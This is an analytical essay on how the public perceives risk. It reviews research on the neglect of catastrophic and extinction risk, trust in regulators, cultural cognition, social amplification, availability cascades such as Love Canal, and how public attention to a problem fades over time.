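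Sunstein argues, by contrast, that once people can picture the worst case, they fear it whatever the odds, and governments respond with rules that cost more than they are worth. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2010) adds that frightened people exaggerate how much good a precaution will do. But Sunstein also thinks people sometimes neglect risks. In insurance experiments, people treated a risk below some threshold as zero and paid nothing, and above the threshold they paid far more than the expected loss. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein even recommends reminding people of real disasters to counter neglect. He and Wiener therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both expect people to ignore a danger they never think about.

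Wiener and Sunstein differ over what makes people notice a catastrophic risk. Suppose scientists warn that someone could engineer a virus that kills everybody. On Wiener's view, the public will pay little attention until it has a smaller outbreak to remember. On Sunstein's view, a vivid enough description could get the public's attention by itself, and people would then demand almost the same protection whether the chance was one in ten or one in 10,000. The polls on AI fit both accounts. Most Americans say they are concerned when Quinnipiac brings up human survival, but in Jain's poll only 6% named AI among their top two issues.

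To say that people fear something too much or too little, we also need to know how much fear would be right. Sunstein can show that the amounts people would pay to avoid an electric shock are inconsistent because the experimenters stated the probability of the shock. Nobody can state the probability of a speculative risk. Sunstein concedes that when people cannot assign probabilities, they might do well to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Fear of the worst case would then not be a mistake. But it is unclear which option the rule favours if stopping a technology could also end in disaster, for example because the technology would have produced the vaccine for a natural plague.

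### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Whether people underreact to extinction also depends on how bad they think it would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between the first two, but he saw a bigger difference between the last two because only extinction rules out all future generations.

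In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students to compare outcomes in which nobody, 80% of humanity or all of humanity dies. They counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. They also randomly assigned some participants to other versions of the question. One group read about zebras dying instead of humans, and another about a catastrophe that made people infertile instead of killing them. The researchers reminded a third group that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, and told a fourth that this future would be better than today in every way.

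| Version | Britons | Americans | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages leave out people who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order, who made up between 8% and 34% of each group. The American result for infertility is close enough to the result for the standard version that chance could explain the difference.

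Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term. The zebra result supports this conclusion, since people presumably feel less for each zebra and so think more about the species. Numbness to large numbers is a poor explanation for the result in the standard version. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only the deaths should find the first step worse, as most participants did.

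Overlooking the future cannot fully explain these answers either, because half of the Britons and most of the Americans who read the reminder still did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some may doubt that it matters whether future people ever exist. When the same researchers had earlier asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Telling participants that the future would be wonderful had a much larger effect, but the description was loaded, and participants may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. People who devote themselves to preventing extinction consistently called it uniquely bad in the standard version, so they differ from the public in what they value as well as in how likely they think the danger is.

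### Likely, but not urgent

Survey evidence counts against the idea that people ignore human extinction because they cannot remember one, since most do not think it very unlikely. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese participants, and about three quarters of each group put it at 1% or more. These estimates are not robust, as other surveys got very different results. Rethink Priorities got a median of about 15% from Americans for extinction from AI alone, while in an older study that asked when extinction would happen, only 3% of people gave a date within a century.

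People's answers about the importance of extinction risk also depended on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The ranks people gave extinction were more spread out than random ranking would produce, with a standard deviation of 2.7 rather than about 2.3. The answers must therefore have bunched towards the two ends, with some people putting extinction near the top and more putting it near the bottom.

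One reason for the low ranking might be that people do not think extinction is likely enough. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% for it to be the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. To test whether this threshold affects people's priorities, the researchers asked half of a further 1,000 Americans to consider first how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. This made the scale of extinction clearer and lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the two halves then divided resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues in almost the same way. A lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change people's priorities either.

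Even the lower threshold is hard to explain if people judge by expected deaths. A 9.5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 760 million. Anyone who used that threshold and judged only by expected deaths would have to deny top priority to the certain destruction of 700 cities of a million people each. Hardly anyone would accept that, so people must be deciding in some other way. This is good evidence for the numbness that Wiener describes. It also fits Sunstein's view that probabilities have little influence, though here the result is low priority rather than panic.

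Some people who expect the world to end may not want to prevent it. For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 Americans and Canadians. Nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans said the world would end in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. That is hard to reconcile with a median estimate of 5% for extinction this century, unless many of them meant something other than extinction. Religious believers, for instance, often expect a better world to follow this one.

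People's willingness to act seems to depend on what they think will cause the end of the world. *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America*, a short news summary from Particle.news, reports that those who expected the end soon and blamed humans saw global threats as more serious and gave more support to drastic action. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. These are correlations, and wanting drastic action on climate change may itself lead people to believe that humans will end the world.

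## How trust and values decide whose warnings people believe

In most of those experiments, the researchers told people how likely a harm was or what a technology did. In ordinary life, people hear these claims from officials, companies, scientists and campaigners, who often contradict one another. Hardly anyone can check whether a reactor would survive an earthquake or whether a company could keep control of a powerful AI, so people have to decide whom to believe. Some researchers think they decide based on whether they trust those in charge of the technology. Others think people accept the warnings that suit their own group's values.

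### Trust in place of knowledge

A passenger who knows nothing about jet engines can still ask whether the airline seems competent and honest. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as the willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing technology, medicine or other matters of public safety.

In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) had 91 students rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each one, and how far they trusted the authorities in charge of it. For hazards the students knew little about, trust was strongly correlated with both perceived risk and perceived benefit. For hazards they knew well, the correlations were not significant. With 91 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.2 to be significant, so trust may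 still have mattered a little for familiar hazards. But the contrast makes sense, because people who know a hazard well can judge it without relying on the authorities.

Trust may also explain part of the tendency to see riskier technologies as less beneficial. When Siegrist and Cvetkovich controlled for trust, the negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit shrank. Someone who distrusts a chemical company will doubt its claims about both the benefits and the safety of its products.

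If these results hold more widely, trust should matter most for speculative risks, where the public has no experience to go on. Yet researchers have often questioned how important trust is. Siegrist (2019) argued in *Trust and Risk Perception* that we should also ask which form of trust people rely on in a given situation. For example, a person might trust a company's engineers to run a reactor well but not its directors to admit a leak.

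### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) blamed conflicts over risk on distrust, not on public ignorance or irrationality. He found that bad news about nuclear energy lowered people's reported trust much more than good news raised it.

Even a perfectly rational person would show this asymmetry, so it isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a well-run plant has an accident in 1% of years and a badly run plant in 10%. An accident then multiplies the odds that the plant is badly run by ten. A year without an accident is much weaker evidence, because 99% of years at a well-run plant and 90% at a badly run one have no accident. It would take about 24 accident-free years to cancel out the effect of one accident on the odds.

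People respond differently to the same news. In two surveys, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's responses depended on their initial trust in the nuclear or food industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Someone who already distrusts the nuclear industry may read about a clean safety inspection and conclude that the inspectors are colluding with the operator. Both trust and distrust can therefore be hard to change.

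### Does trust shape attitudes, or the reverse?

People's trust in regulators may be a result of their attitude to a technology rather than its cause. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, examined this possibility with three sets of British survey data on genetically modified food. Trust in regulators might make the food seem less risky and therefore more acceptable, or people's general attitude to the food might shape how much they trust its regulators. Poortinga and Pidgeon favoured the second explanation.

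The two accounts predict different patterns of correlation. Suppose a survey finds a correlation of −0.5 between trust and perceived risk, and −0.8 between perceived risk and acceptance. The table shows the correlation each account then predicts between trust and acceptance.

| Account | Correlation between trust and acceptance |
|---|---|
| Trust lowers perceived risk, which raises acceptance | 0.40 |
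| Acceptance shapes both trust and perceived risk | 0.63 |

In a simple causal chain, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations between adjacent variables. In the first row, perceived risk is in the middle, so the unknown correlation is −0.5 times −0.8, or 0.4. In the second row, acceptance is in the middle, so −0.5 must equal −0.8 times the unknown correlation, which makes it about 0.63.

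A result near 0.63 would count against the first account, but it would not prove that attitudes come first, because the same correlations would appear if trust changed people's general attitude and that attitude then changed how risky the food seemed. A single survey can at best show which of trust, attitude and perceived risk lies between the other two, and only if its questions measure all three well.

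An experiment could test whether trust in the food regulator affects how risky people think modified food is, or the other way around. Researchers could tell a random half of their participants that the regulator had hidden test results about an unrelated product, such as a brand of cookware, and see whether they then rated modified food as riskier. The product must be unrelated because hidden results about modified food would themselves be evidence that it is dangerous. To test the reverse effect, the researchers could give other participants good news about modified food and see whether they trusted the regulator more. Both effects might well be real.

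### Fears that suit a way of life

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people's attitudes toward risk come from their ideas about how society should work. Calling an activity dangerous gives people a reason to restrict it and to blame those who do it, so Douglas and Wildavsky expected people to see danger in conduct they already disapprove of and to overlook it in conduct their way of life depends on.

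The cultural theory of risk describes ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is the extent to which people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. "Grid" is the extent to which rank, sex or family determines what a person may do. The theory predicts that people who favour free competition will dismiss warnings about industry, since believing them would lead to regulation. Those who respect rank should dismiss them too, since the warnings suggest that the people at the top are incompetent. Egalitarians with a strong sense of community should believe the warnings, because they already blame industry for inequality and greed.

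In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan uses "cultural cognition" to mean the tendency to accept or reject claims about risk according to the values of one's own group. He proposed that this tendency arises because individuals have their own reasons to share their group's beliefs, apart from any benefit to the group. People depend on friends and colleagues for support and esteem, and can lose both by holding an unpopular opinion. An oil refinery worker who worries about climate change may find that his coworkers avoid him, while his opinion has practically no effect on the climate.

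Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues measure values on two scales. One runs from hierarchical to egalitarian and includes statements such as "The women's rights movement has gone too far." The other runs from individualist to communitarian and includes a question about whether the government interferes too much in people's lives. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, white men on average saw less environmental risk than everyone else. This well-known difference came entirely from white men with hierarchical values.

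### The nanotechnology experiment

Values and opinions about familiar risks develop together over many years, so it is hard to tell which came first. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) therefore studied nanotechnology, which was new to most people. For their paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a polling company surveyed about 1,850 American adults online in December 2006. Over 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but most still gave an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

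Polls had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, and some researchers inferred that the public would warm to it as people learned about it. To test this, the team gave about 1,500 participants only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Neither paragraph mentioned machines that copy themselves. Everyone then rated the benefits relative to the risks on a four-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more relative benefit.

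| Average answer | Definition only | Definition and two paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information moved the two groups apart without making people as a whole more favourable to nanotechnology. People who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, which their knowledge of nanotechnology can hardly explain. They tended to be individualists, so their values probably made them both curious about nanotechnology and relaxed about its risks.

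The split was much smaller than accounts of the experiment often suggest. Kahan reports that without information, 61% of both groups thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and that with information, 86% of one group and 23% of the other did. These percentages are a statistical model's predictions, not counts of answers. If everyone had chosen one of the two middle answers, shares of 86% and 23% would have put the groups' averages 0.63 apart, but they were 0.24 apart.

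The evidence for even this smaller split is modest. The 350 people who read the paragraphs fell into four types, which averaged fewer than 90 people each. The team also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance because they count only differences in the predicted direction. Kahan and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become a political fight like nuclear power, but it never did.

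### Who counts as an expert

Kahan's later experiments on cultural cognition suggest that people respect experts but disagree about who the experts are. In one, participants judged whether a book's author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. The author always had a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, a prestigious US scientific body. The researchers randomly varied whether an extract from the book described the risk as high or low. Participants were far more likely to call the author an expert when the extract matched the view typical of people with their values.

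People who judge experts in this way will come to believe that most scientists agree with them. In a survey by the same team, egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists disagreed widely about what most experts thought about climate change, nuclear waste and gun control. Each group misjudged scientific opinion whenever the Academy's reports contradicted the view it favoured. A survey may therefore find a gap between experts and the public even though many respondents believe the experts agree with them.

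In the book experiment, people's attitudes determined whom they trusted, as Poortinga and Pidgeon had argued about food. Another of Kahan's experiments found that whom people trust can also affect their attitudes. The researchers gave some of 1,500 Americans arguments for and against vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. For some participants, they attributed each argument to an invented professor whose photograph and book titles suggested particular values. Participants disagreed with each other more when each argument came from the kind of person they would expect to make it, and less when a professor who seemed to share their values defended the position they were inclined to reject. The arguments were the same, so the professors must have caused the difference.

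Whether people believe a warning can also depend on the policy proposed in response. Kahan's team had people read a newspaper article about a scientific report on global warming. In one version the scientists recommended stricter pollution controls, and in the other, more nuclear power. Hierarchists and individualists were more likely to believe the climate findings when the scientists recommended nuclear power, although the remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming.

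### Does education bring people together?

If people followed their group only because they could not understand the science, those who understood more would disagree less. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 1,540 Americans. Participants answered factual questions about science, did arithmetic problems and rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists 3.15.

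People who scored higher on science and arithmetic were further apart in their concern. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also grew with knowledge. The two correlations are small. Squaring them shows that knowledge accounted for 0.6% of the variance in concern in the first group and 1.4% in the second. The study is therefore stronger evidence that education doesn't close the gap than that it widens it.

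Kahan and colleagues suggested that people who reason well use their skill to defend their group's position, an idea known as motivated numeracy. The main evidence came from an experiment in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), in which people interpreted a table of results. Here is a made-up example about a ban on carrying handguns.

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
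| Cities with the ban | 200 | 60 |
| Cities without the ban | 90 | 15 |

In the table about guns, crime fell in 77% of the cities with a ban and 86% of those without one, but a hasty reader notices that 200 is the biggest number and concludes that the ban worked. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the table was about a treatment for skin rashes. When it was about guns, their answers split along political lines at least as much as those of people who were bad with numbers.

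This result has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Kahan had blamed earlier failures to replicate it on small, unrepresentative samples, so they used a probability sample twice the size of the original and confirmed with one of the original researchers that it was adequate. People were 9 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped them just as much when it didn't.

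Stagnaro and colleagues also counted the earlier attempts by other teams. One in Australia had found the effect, six had not, and three had mixed results. They classed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect. Either way, the claim that clever people are more biased now has little experimental support, though the claim that people are biased towards their own side has held up.

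These replications did not retest the 2012 survey, so its finding about climate change may still be correct. But there are other ways to explain it. For example, people who know more science may also follow politics more closely, and so know better what their side thinks.

### How much values explain

Critics have also questioned how well anyone can measure cultural values. The first scales for testing cultural theory, devised by Wildavsky's student Karl Dake, measured each way of life separately. People often gave inconsistent answers to questions on the same scale, and many scored high on two outlooks that are supposed to be opposites, in which case the theory makes no clear prediction about what they will fear. Kahan avoids this problem by treating each pair of opposites as the two ends of one scale, and Americans answer those questions fairly consistently.

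A more serious problem is that many of the questions are about politics. Someone who agrees that government regulations are nearly always a waste of money is unlikely to welcome claims that would justify more regulation. When such answers predict views on climate change, one political opinion may be predicting another. Kahan and colleagues replied that the gap over climate change was larger than party and ideology would predict. But thirty detailed questions about regulation, welfare and equality should predict a person's opinions better than a party label does, even if they measure nothing deeper than politics.

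Researchers also disagree about how much values account for differences between individuals. Sjöberg, who had made a similar complaint about the psychometric paradigm, found that cultural theory explained only a small part of these differences. Kahan's results look more impressive partly because they often compare groups that differ on both dimensions of values. The averages of 7.4 and 3.15 leave out hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists. American politicians had also been fighting over climate change for years, so values probably predict less about hazards that are not politically divisive.

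Most of this evidence is American. Critics found that Dake's questions worked poorly when translated into Swedish or Portuguese, and Kahan suspects that his own would too. Douglas herself thought they had an American feel, especially the questions about hierarchy, several of which are about race. Kahan answers that researchers should write new questions for each country. That is reasonable, but it means we can learn little from the theory's success in the United States about how well it works elsewhere.

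The theory is also hard to apply to a new technology, because we first need to know what the technology means to each group. Hierarchical individualists worried *more* than others about the HPV vaccine, which they associated with premarital sex and government compulsion. AI could provoke either reaction. If people see it as a profitable industry that campaigners want to restrain, they should divide over it much as they do over climate change, which fits YouGov's finding that concern rose mainly among liberals. But hierarchists who see AI as a threat to the authority of parents, priests or generals would also have reason to fear it.

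## How events, media and repetition spread concern

Concern about a hazard sometimes multiplies within weeks and later fades. People's values and their trust in officials change too slowly to explain this. Several theories focus on what happens after an accident or a warning, when journalists report it and people talk about it. Others address why people lose interest again.

### From a bad cheese to an industry's losses

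In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prized cheese, because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made the cheese.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) used this case to illustrate a framework for studying how media, institutions and groups strengthen or weaken the public response to a hazard. They wanted to know why some risks that experts considered minor caused great alarm, while radon and driving without a seat belt drew little public notice.

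When a chemical plant leaks solvent into a river, the first sources of information are the people who saw, smelled or measured the leak, and they select what to pass on. In 1984, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the pesticide ethylene dibromide while the public was worried about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol was also exposing people to the chemical.

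The information then travels through the news media and through friends, neighbours and colleagues. Kasperson and colleagues call these people and organisations "amplification stations" because each can add to the information or leave parts out. They expected alarm to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it, when the presentation is dramatic, and when the words call up frightening images, as "dump" does. Heavy coverage may raise alarm even if it is balanced, because reassuring claims do not seem to cancel out frightening ones.

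Next, people interpret what they have heard. They rely on mental shortcuts, discuss it with their own group, and ask whether the leak means worse is coming. Then they act on their conclusions. Customers boycott the company, house prices near the plant fall, insurers charge more, and the government writes new rules.

These secondary effects can alarm people too, and can spread to other companies, as they did to the French cheesemakers, or to other technologies. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a 2022 review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, describes British workshops about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants remembered assurances that fracking, which extracts gas by fracturing rock, was safe, so they were suspicious of similar assurances about carbon removal. The public response can even change the physical danger. After the accident at Three Mile Island, operators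 shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are the riskiest phases of operation.

### Why a small accident can alarm more than a large one

A signal event is an incident that alarms people because of what it suggests about future harm, not because of the damage it did. Kasperson and colleagues observed that a train wreck can kill many people without alarming the public much, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may cause far more concern if people take it to mean that nobody has the technology under control.

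This reaction can be reasonable. In a country that has a fatal train crash most years, people learn almost nothing new about the danger of trains from one more. But suppose engineers estimate that a new kind of plant will have one accident every 10,000 years of operation, and one happens within the first 100 years. If the estimate was right, the chance of this was about 1%. Unless people had strong reasons to trust the estimate, they should now suspect that the risk is higher, even if the accident hurt nobody.

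Signal events include more than accidents. When an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that managers are hiding something, and they may take a dispute among scientists as a sign that no one understands the risk. Even reassurance can increase concern, because if regulators say that a contaminant is much less dangerous than other things, people may decide that the regulators don't care about those who will be harmed. For a speculative risk, such signals are nearly all the public has to judge by, as with the AI warnings of September 2026.

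If the explanation is right, accidents in unfamiliar systems should cause more alarm than accidents in familiar ones that did similar damage. A fair test would also have to compare accidents that received similar news coverage, since reporters may prefer to cover reactor accidents over train accidents.

### Two reasons to repeat a claim

In an availability cascade, repetition makes a claim seem truer, which leads more people to repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, distinguish two processes. In an informational cascade, people repeat a claim because they believe it, having concluded that so many others can't be wrong. In a reputational cascade, people who have doubts join in or keep quiet because they don't want to look callous. Most real cascades probably involve both.

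Even people who care only about the truth can mislead one another. Suppose residents at a town meeting take turns saying whether an old dump is dangerous. They start with no opinion, but each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. Each hears earlier speakers' conclusions but not their clues, and trusts her own clue when the evidence is tied. If the first two speakers both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so a hundred people may agree on the strength of two clues. If the dump is really safe, the town has a one in five chance of settling on the wrong answer, although counting everyone's clues would almost always give the right one.

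Such a cascade can start only if people have little reliable information of their own. They must also differ in how easily they are persuaded, or everybody would change their minds at once. If a plane crash frightens millions of people independently of one another, their fear is not a cascade.

Campaigners can start cascades deliberately. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, warned that Alar, a chemical used on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. It planned to spread the message through so many media outlets that people could not avoid it. Demand for apples had already plummeted by the time the EPA announced its own estimate of one in 111,000, which it later lowered to one in 250,000. Kuran and Sunstein use Alar as an example of a harmful cascade, though they note a competing view that the warning rested on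 solid science. They also think such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. The area became a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses, with a school and a playground on the site of the canal.

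After several years of heavy rain, the Love Canal chemical dump overflowed in 1976, and newspapers began to report residents' stories of burned children and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The EPA confirmed the results in early 1978 but did not consider the levels threatening. That summer Lois Gibbs, a resident who had read the newspaper stories, went door to door organising protests. In August the state's health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and called for pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. Other residents asked why their own health mattered less. Two weeks later the state agreed to move 239 families.

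Fear grew again in 1979, when new studies reported very high rates of miscarriage and other illnesses. Another study found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page in May 1980 before other scientists had reviewed it. Scientists later discredited all this research. A panel the governor appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this made little difference. Residents held two EPA officials hostage that May, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed the Superfund law before the end of the year, providing $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

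Kuran and Sunstein think both motives shaped these events. Residents could not interpret the health department's tables of blood counts, so they relied on each other. Officials who doubted the danger knew people would accuse them of a cover-up. This is plausible, but Kuran and Sunstein offer no record of what residents or officials believed in private, so they cannot show how many were hiding doubts. Some of the alarm may not have been a cascade, since Whalen's talk of a "great and imminent peril" could have frightened many people independently.

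Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking people the same question publicly and anonymously. If the answers matched, the desire for a good reputation would explain little. If people who knew nothing of their neighbours' opinions were just as alarmed as everyone else, the alarm would not be a cascade. How long the alarm lasts is a less useful test, because Kuran and Sunstein call beliefs formed in this way fragile but also write that mass delusions may last indefinitely.

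They are confident that the alarm at Love Canal was excessive. They cite follow-up studies by the state health department that found no abnormal health trends, and a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples that found no evidence of contamination. They also argue that governments could have saved far more lives by spending the Superfund money on improving diets. Stephen Klaidman had already described Love Canal as an exaggerated crisis in Wilson Quarterly (1991). Gibbs concluded instead that the government protects people from poisoning only when they force it to.

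The evidence that residents suffered serious harm was poor, but Kuran and Sunstein overstate the evidence that they suffered none. If about 3,000 people lived in the relocated households, a cancer that normally affects one person in 1,000 would cause about three cases. Even if contamination doubled that to six, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance. Some cancers also take decades to appear. For the follow-up health studies, Kuran and Sunstein rely on a booklet about "unfounded health scares", which is not a neutral source. They also question whether any contamination occurred, although they had just reported carcinogens in the basements.

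Nobody had the later studies in 1978, when the state moved families out of a neighbourhood built around a chemical dump. Moving them could have been a sensible precaution even if it turned out to be unnecessary. The argument against Superfund is stronger, because by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to it and there had been plenty of time to compare waste sites with other dangers.

### Why attention fades

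The public seldom stays interested in a problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only some experts or interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers, for example, dislike smog but want to keep their cars. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue catches their attention. In the last stage, the issue returns to the news only now and then, though agencies created when interest was at its peak usually continue to operate.

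Downs expected public attention to rise and then fade for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not intrinsically exciting. Speculative risks meet the first condition in an extreme form, since nobody has been harmed yet. Whether they meet the third depends on how often newsworthy events occur.

Downs relied on impressions rather than measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for cycles by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, but some period has to be the busiest even without a cycle. The busiest period for natural resources, 1970 to mid-1982, had only 29% of that area's changes, compared with about 25% if they had been evenly spread. For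 the environment, Downs's own example, 67% of the changes came in those years. The data end in mid-1982, so they cannot show whether activity then declined.

Peters and Hogwood also found that activity in several areas averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This fits Downs's view that a problem does not become as obscure as it once was. But activity in housing, which peaked in the 1940s, was no higher afterwards than before. Changes in government organisations are also only an indirect sign of public attention.

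Polls suggest that Downs was describing salience more than concern. According to a review of a decade of polls by the research institute Resources for the Future, pollution largely disappeared from the problems Americans named as the country's biggest, yet support for protecting the environment lasted. Fear itself can also subside, as it did with genetically modified food when news coverage declined. However, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* notes that people continued to see less benefit in the food for at least a year.

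Downs's theory would be wrong if public attention usually followed a problem's real severity, or stayed high for decades while the problem remained unsolved. A single issue that never fades would not refute the theory, because Downs did not claim that every issue fades.

### A limited stock of worry

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can worry only so much, so a new threat reduces their worry about old ones. Psychologists proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and it seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when more people expressed doubts about climate change.

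The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test of the idea that new worries displace old ones. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% thought the reverse. When the question was about Britain alone, the two shares were almost equal.

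Attention did fall, with the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropping from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. People apparently talked about climate change less than half as much while thinking it just as serious. The pollution polls had shown the same difference between salience and concern. Two smaller surveys also supported this conclusion. An American survey in April 2020 found little sign that people have a limited stock of worry, and a British one found that climate change had come to seem more urgent.

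Still, Evensen and colleagues measured what people believed about climate change, not how much they worried about it. Someone preoccupied with a sick parent may worry less about climate change while considering it as serious as ever. News of wildfires and climate protests between the two surveys may also have raised concern and hidden a fall caused by the pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts, and describes the evidence as mixed.

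Another survey, *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, found that people whom the pandemic affected more strongly emotionally also tended to think the risks of climate change were greater. This doesn't refute the idea that people have a limited stock of worry, because it compares different people, and some people worry more than others about everything. To refute the idea, researchers would have to measure the same people's worry about many threats before and after a new one appeared, and find that worry about the new threat rose while worry about the others stayed the same.

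### Does the amplification framework explain too much?

The 1988 social amplification framework can accommodate cascades, fading attention and almost anything else that might affect public concern. Its critics consider this a weakness, because neither alarm at a minor hazard nor indifference to a major one could show that the framework is wrong. The first would count as society amplifying the risk, and the second as society attenuating it.

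Later research illustrates the difficulty. A study described in Kasperson and colleagues' 2022 review found that social media amplified a risk among some audiences while attenuating it among others. Another study applied the framework to the American opioid crisis. The framework helped the researchers organise the history, including the muted public response before 2011, but did not help them predict or judge how society responded. Kasperson and colleagues accept that they have "a conceptual framework and not a theory", and defend it as a way to organise evidence and suggest hypotheses. This is a much smaller claim than the comprehensive theory they hoped for in 1988.

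*Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. This is some evidence that amplification follows a pattern, but finding a pattern in past events is easier than predicting new ones. Researchers could test the pattern by turning it into a formula and applying it to new accidents before the public reacts. If the formula predicted alarm no better than the number of deaths did, the features it used would not explain why some events cause more alarm than others. The formula could not include the total amount of news coverage, because journalists also write more about things that already frighten people.

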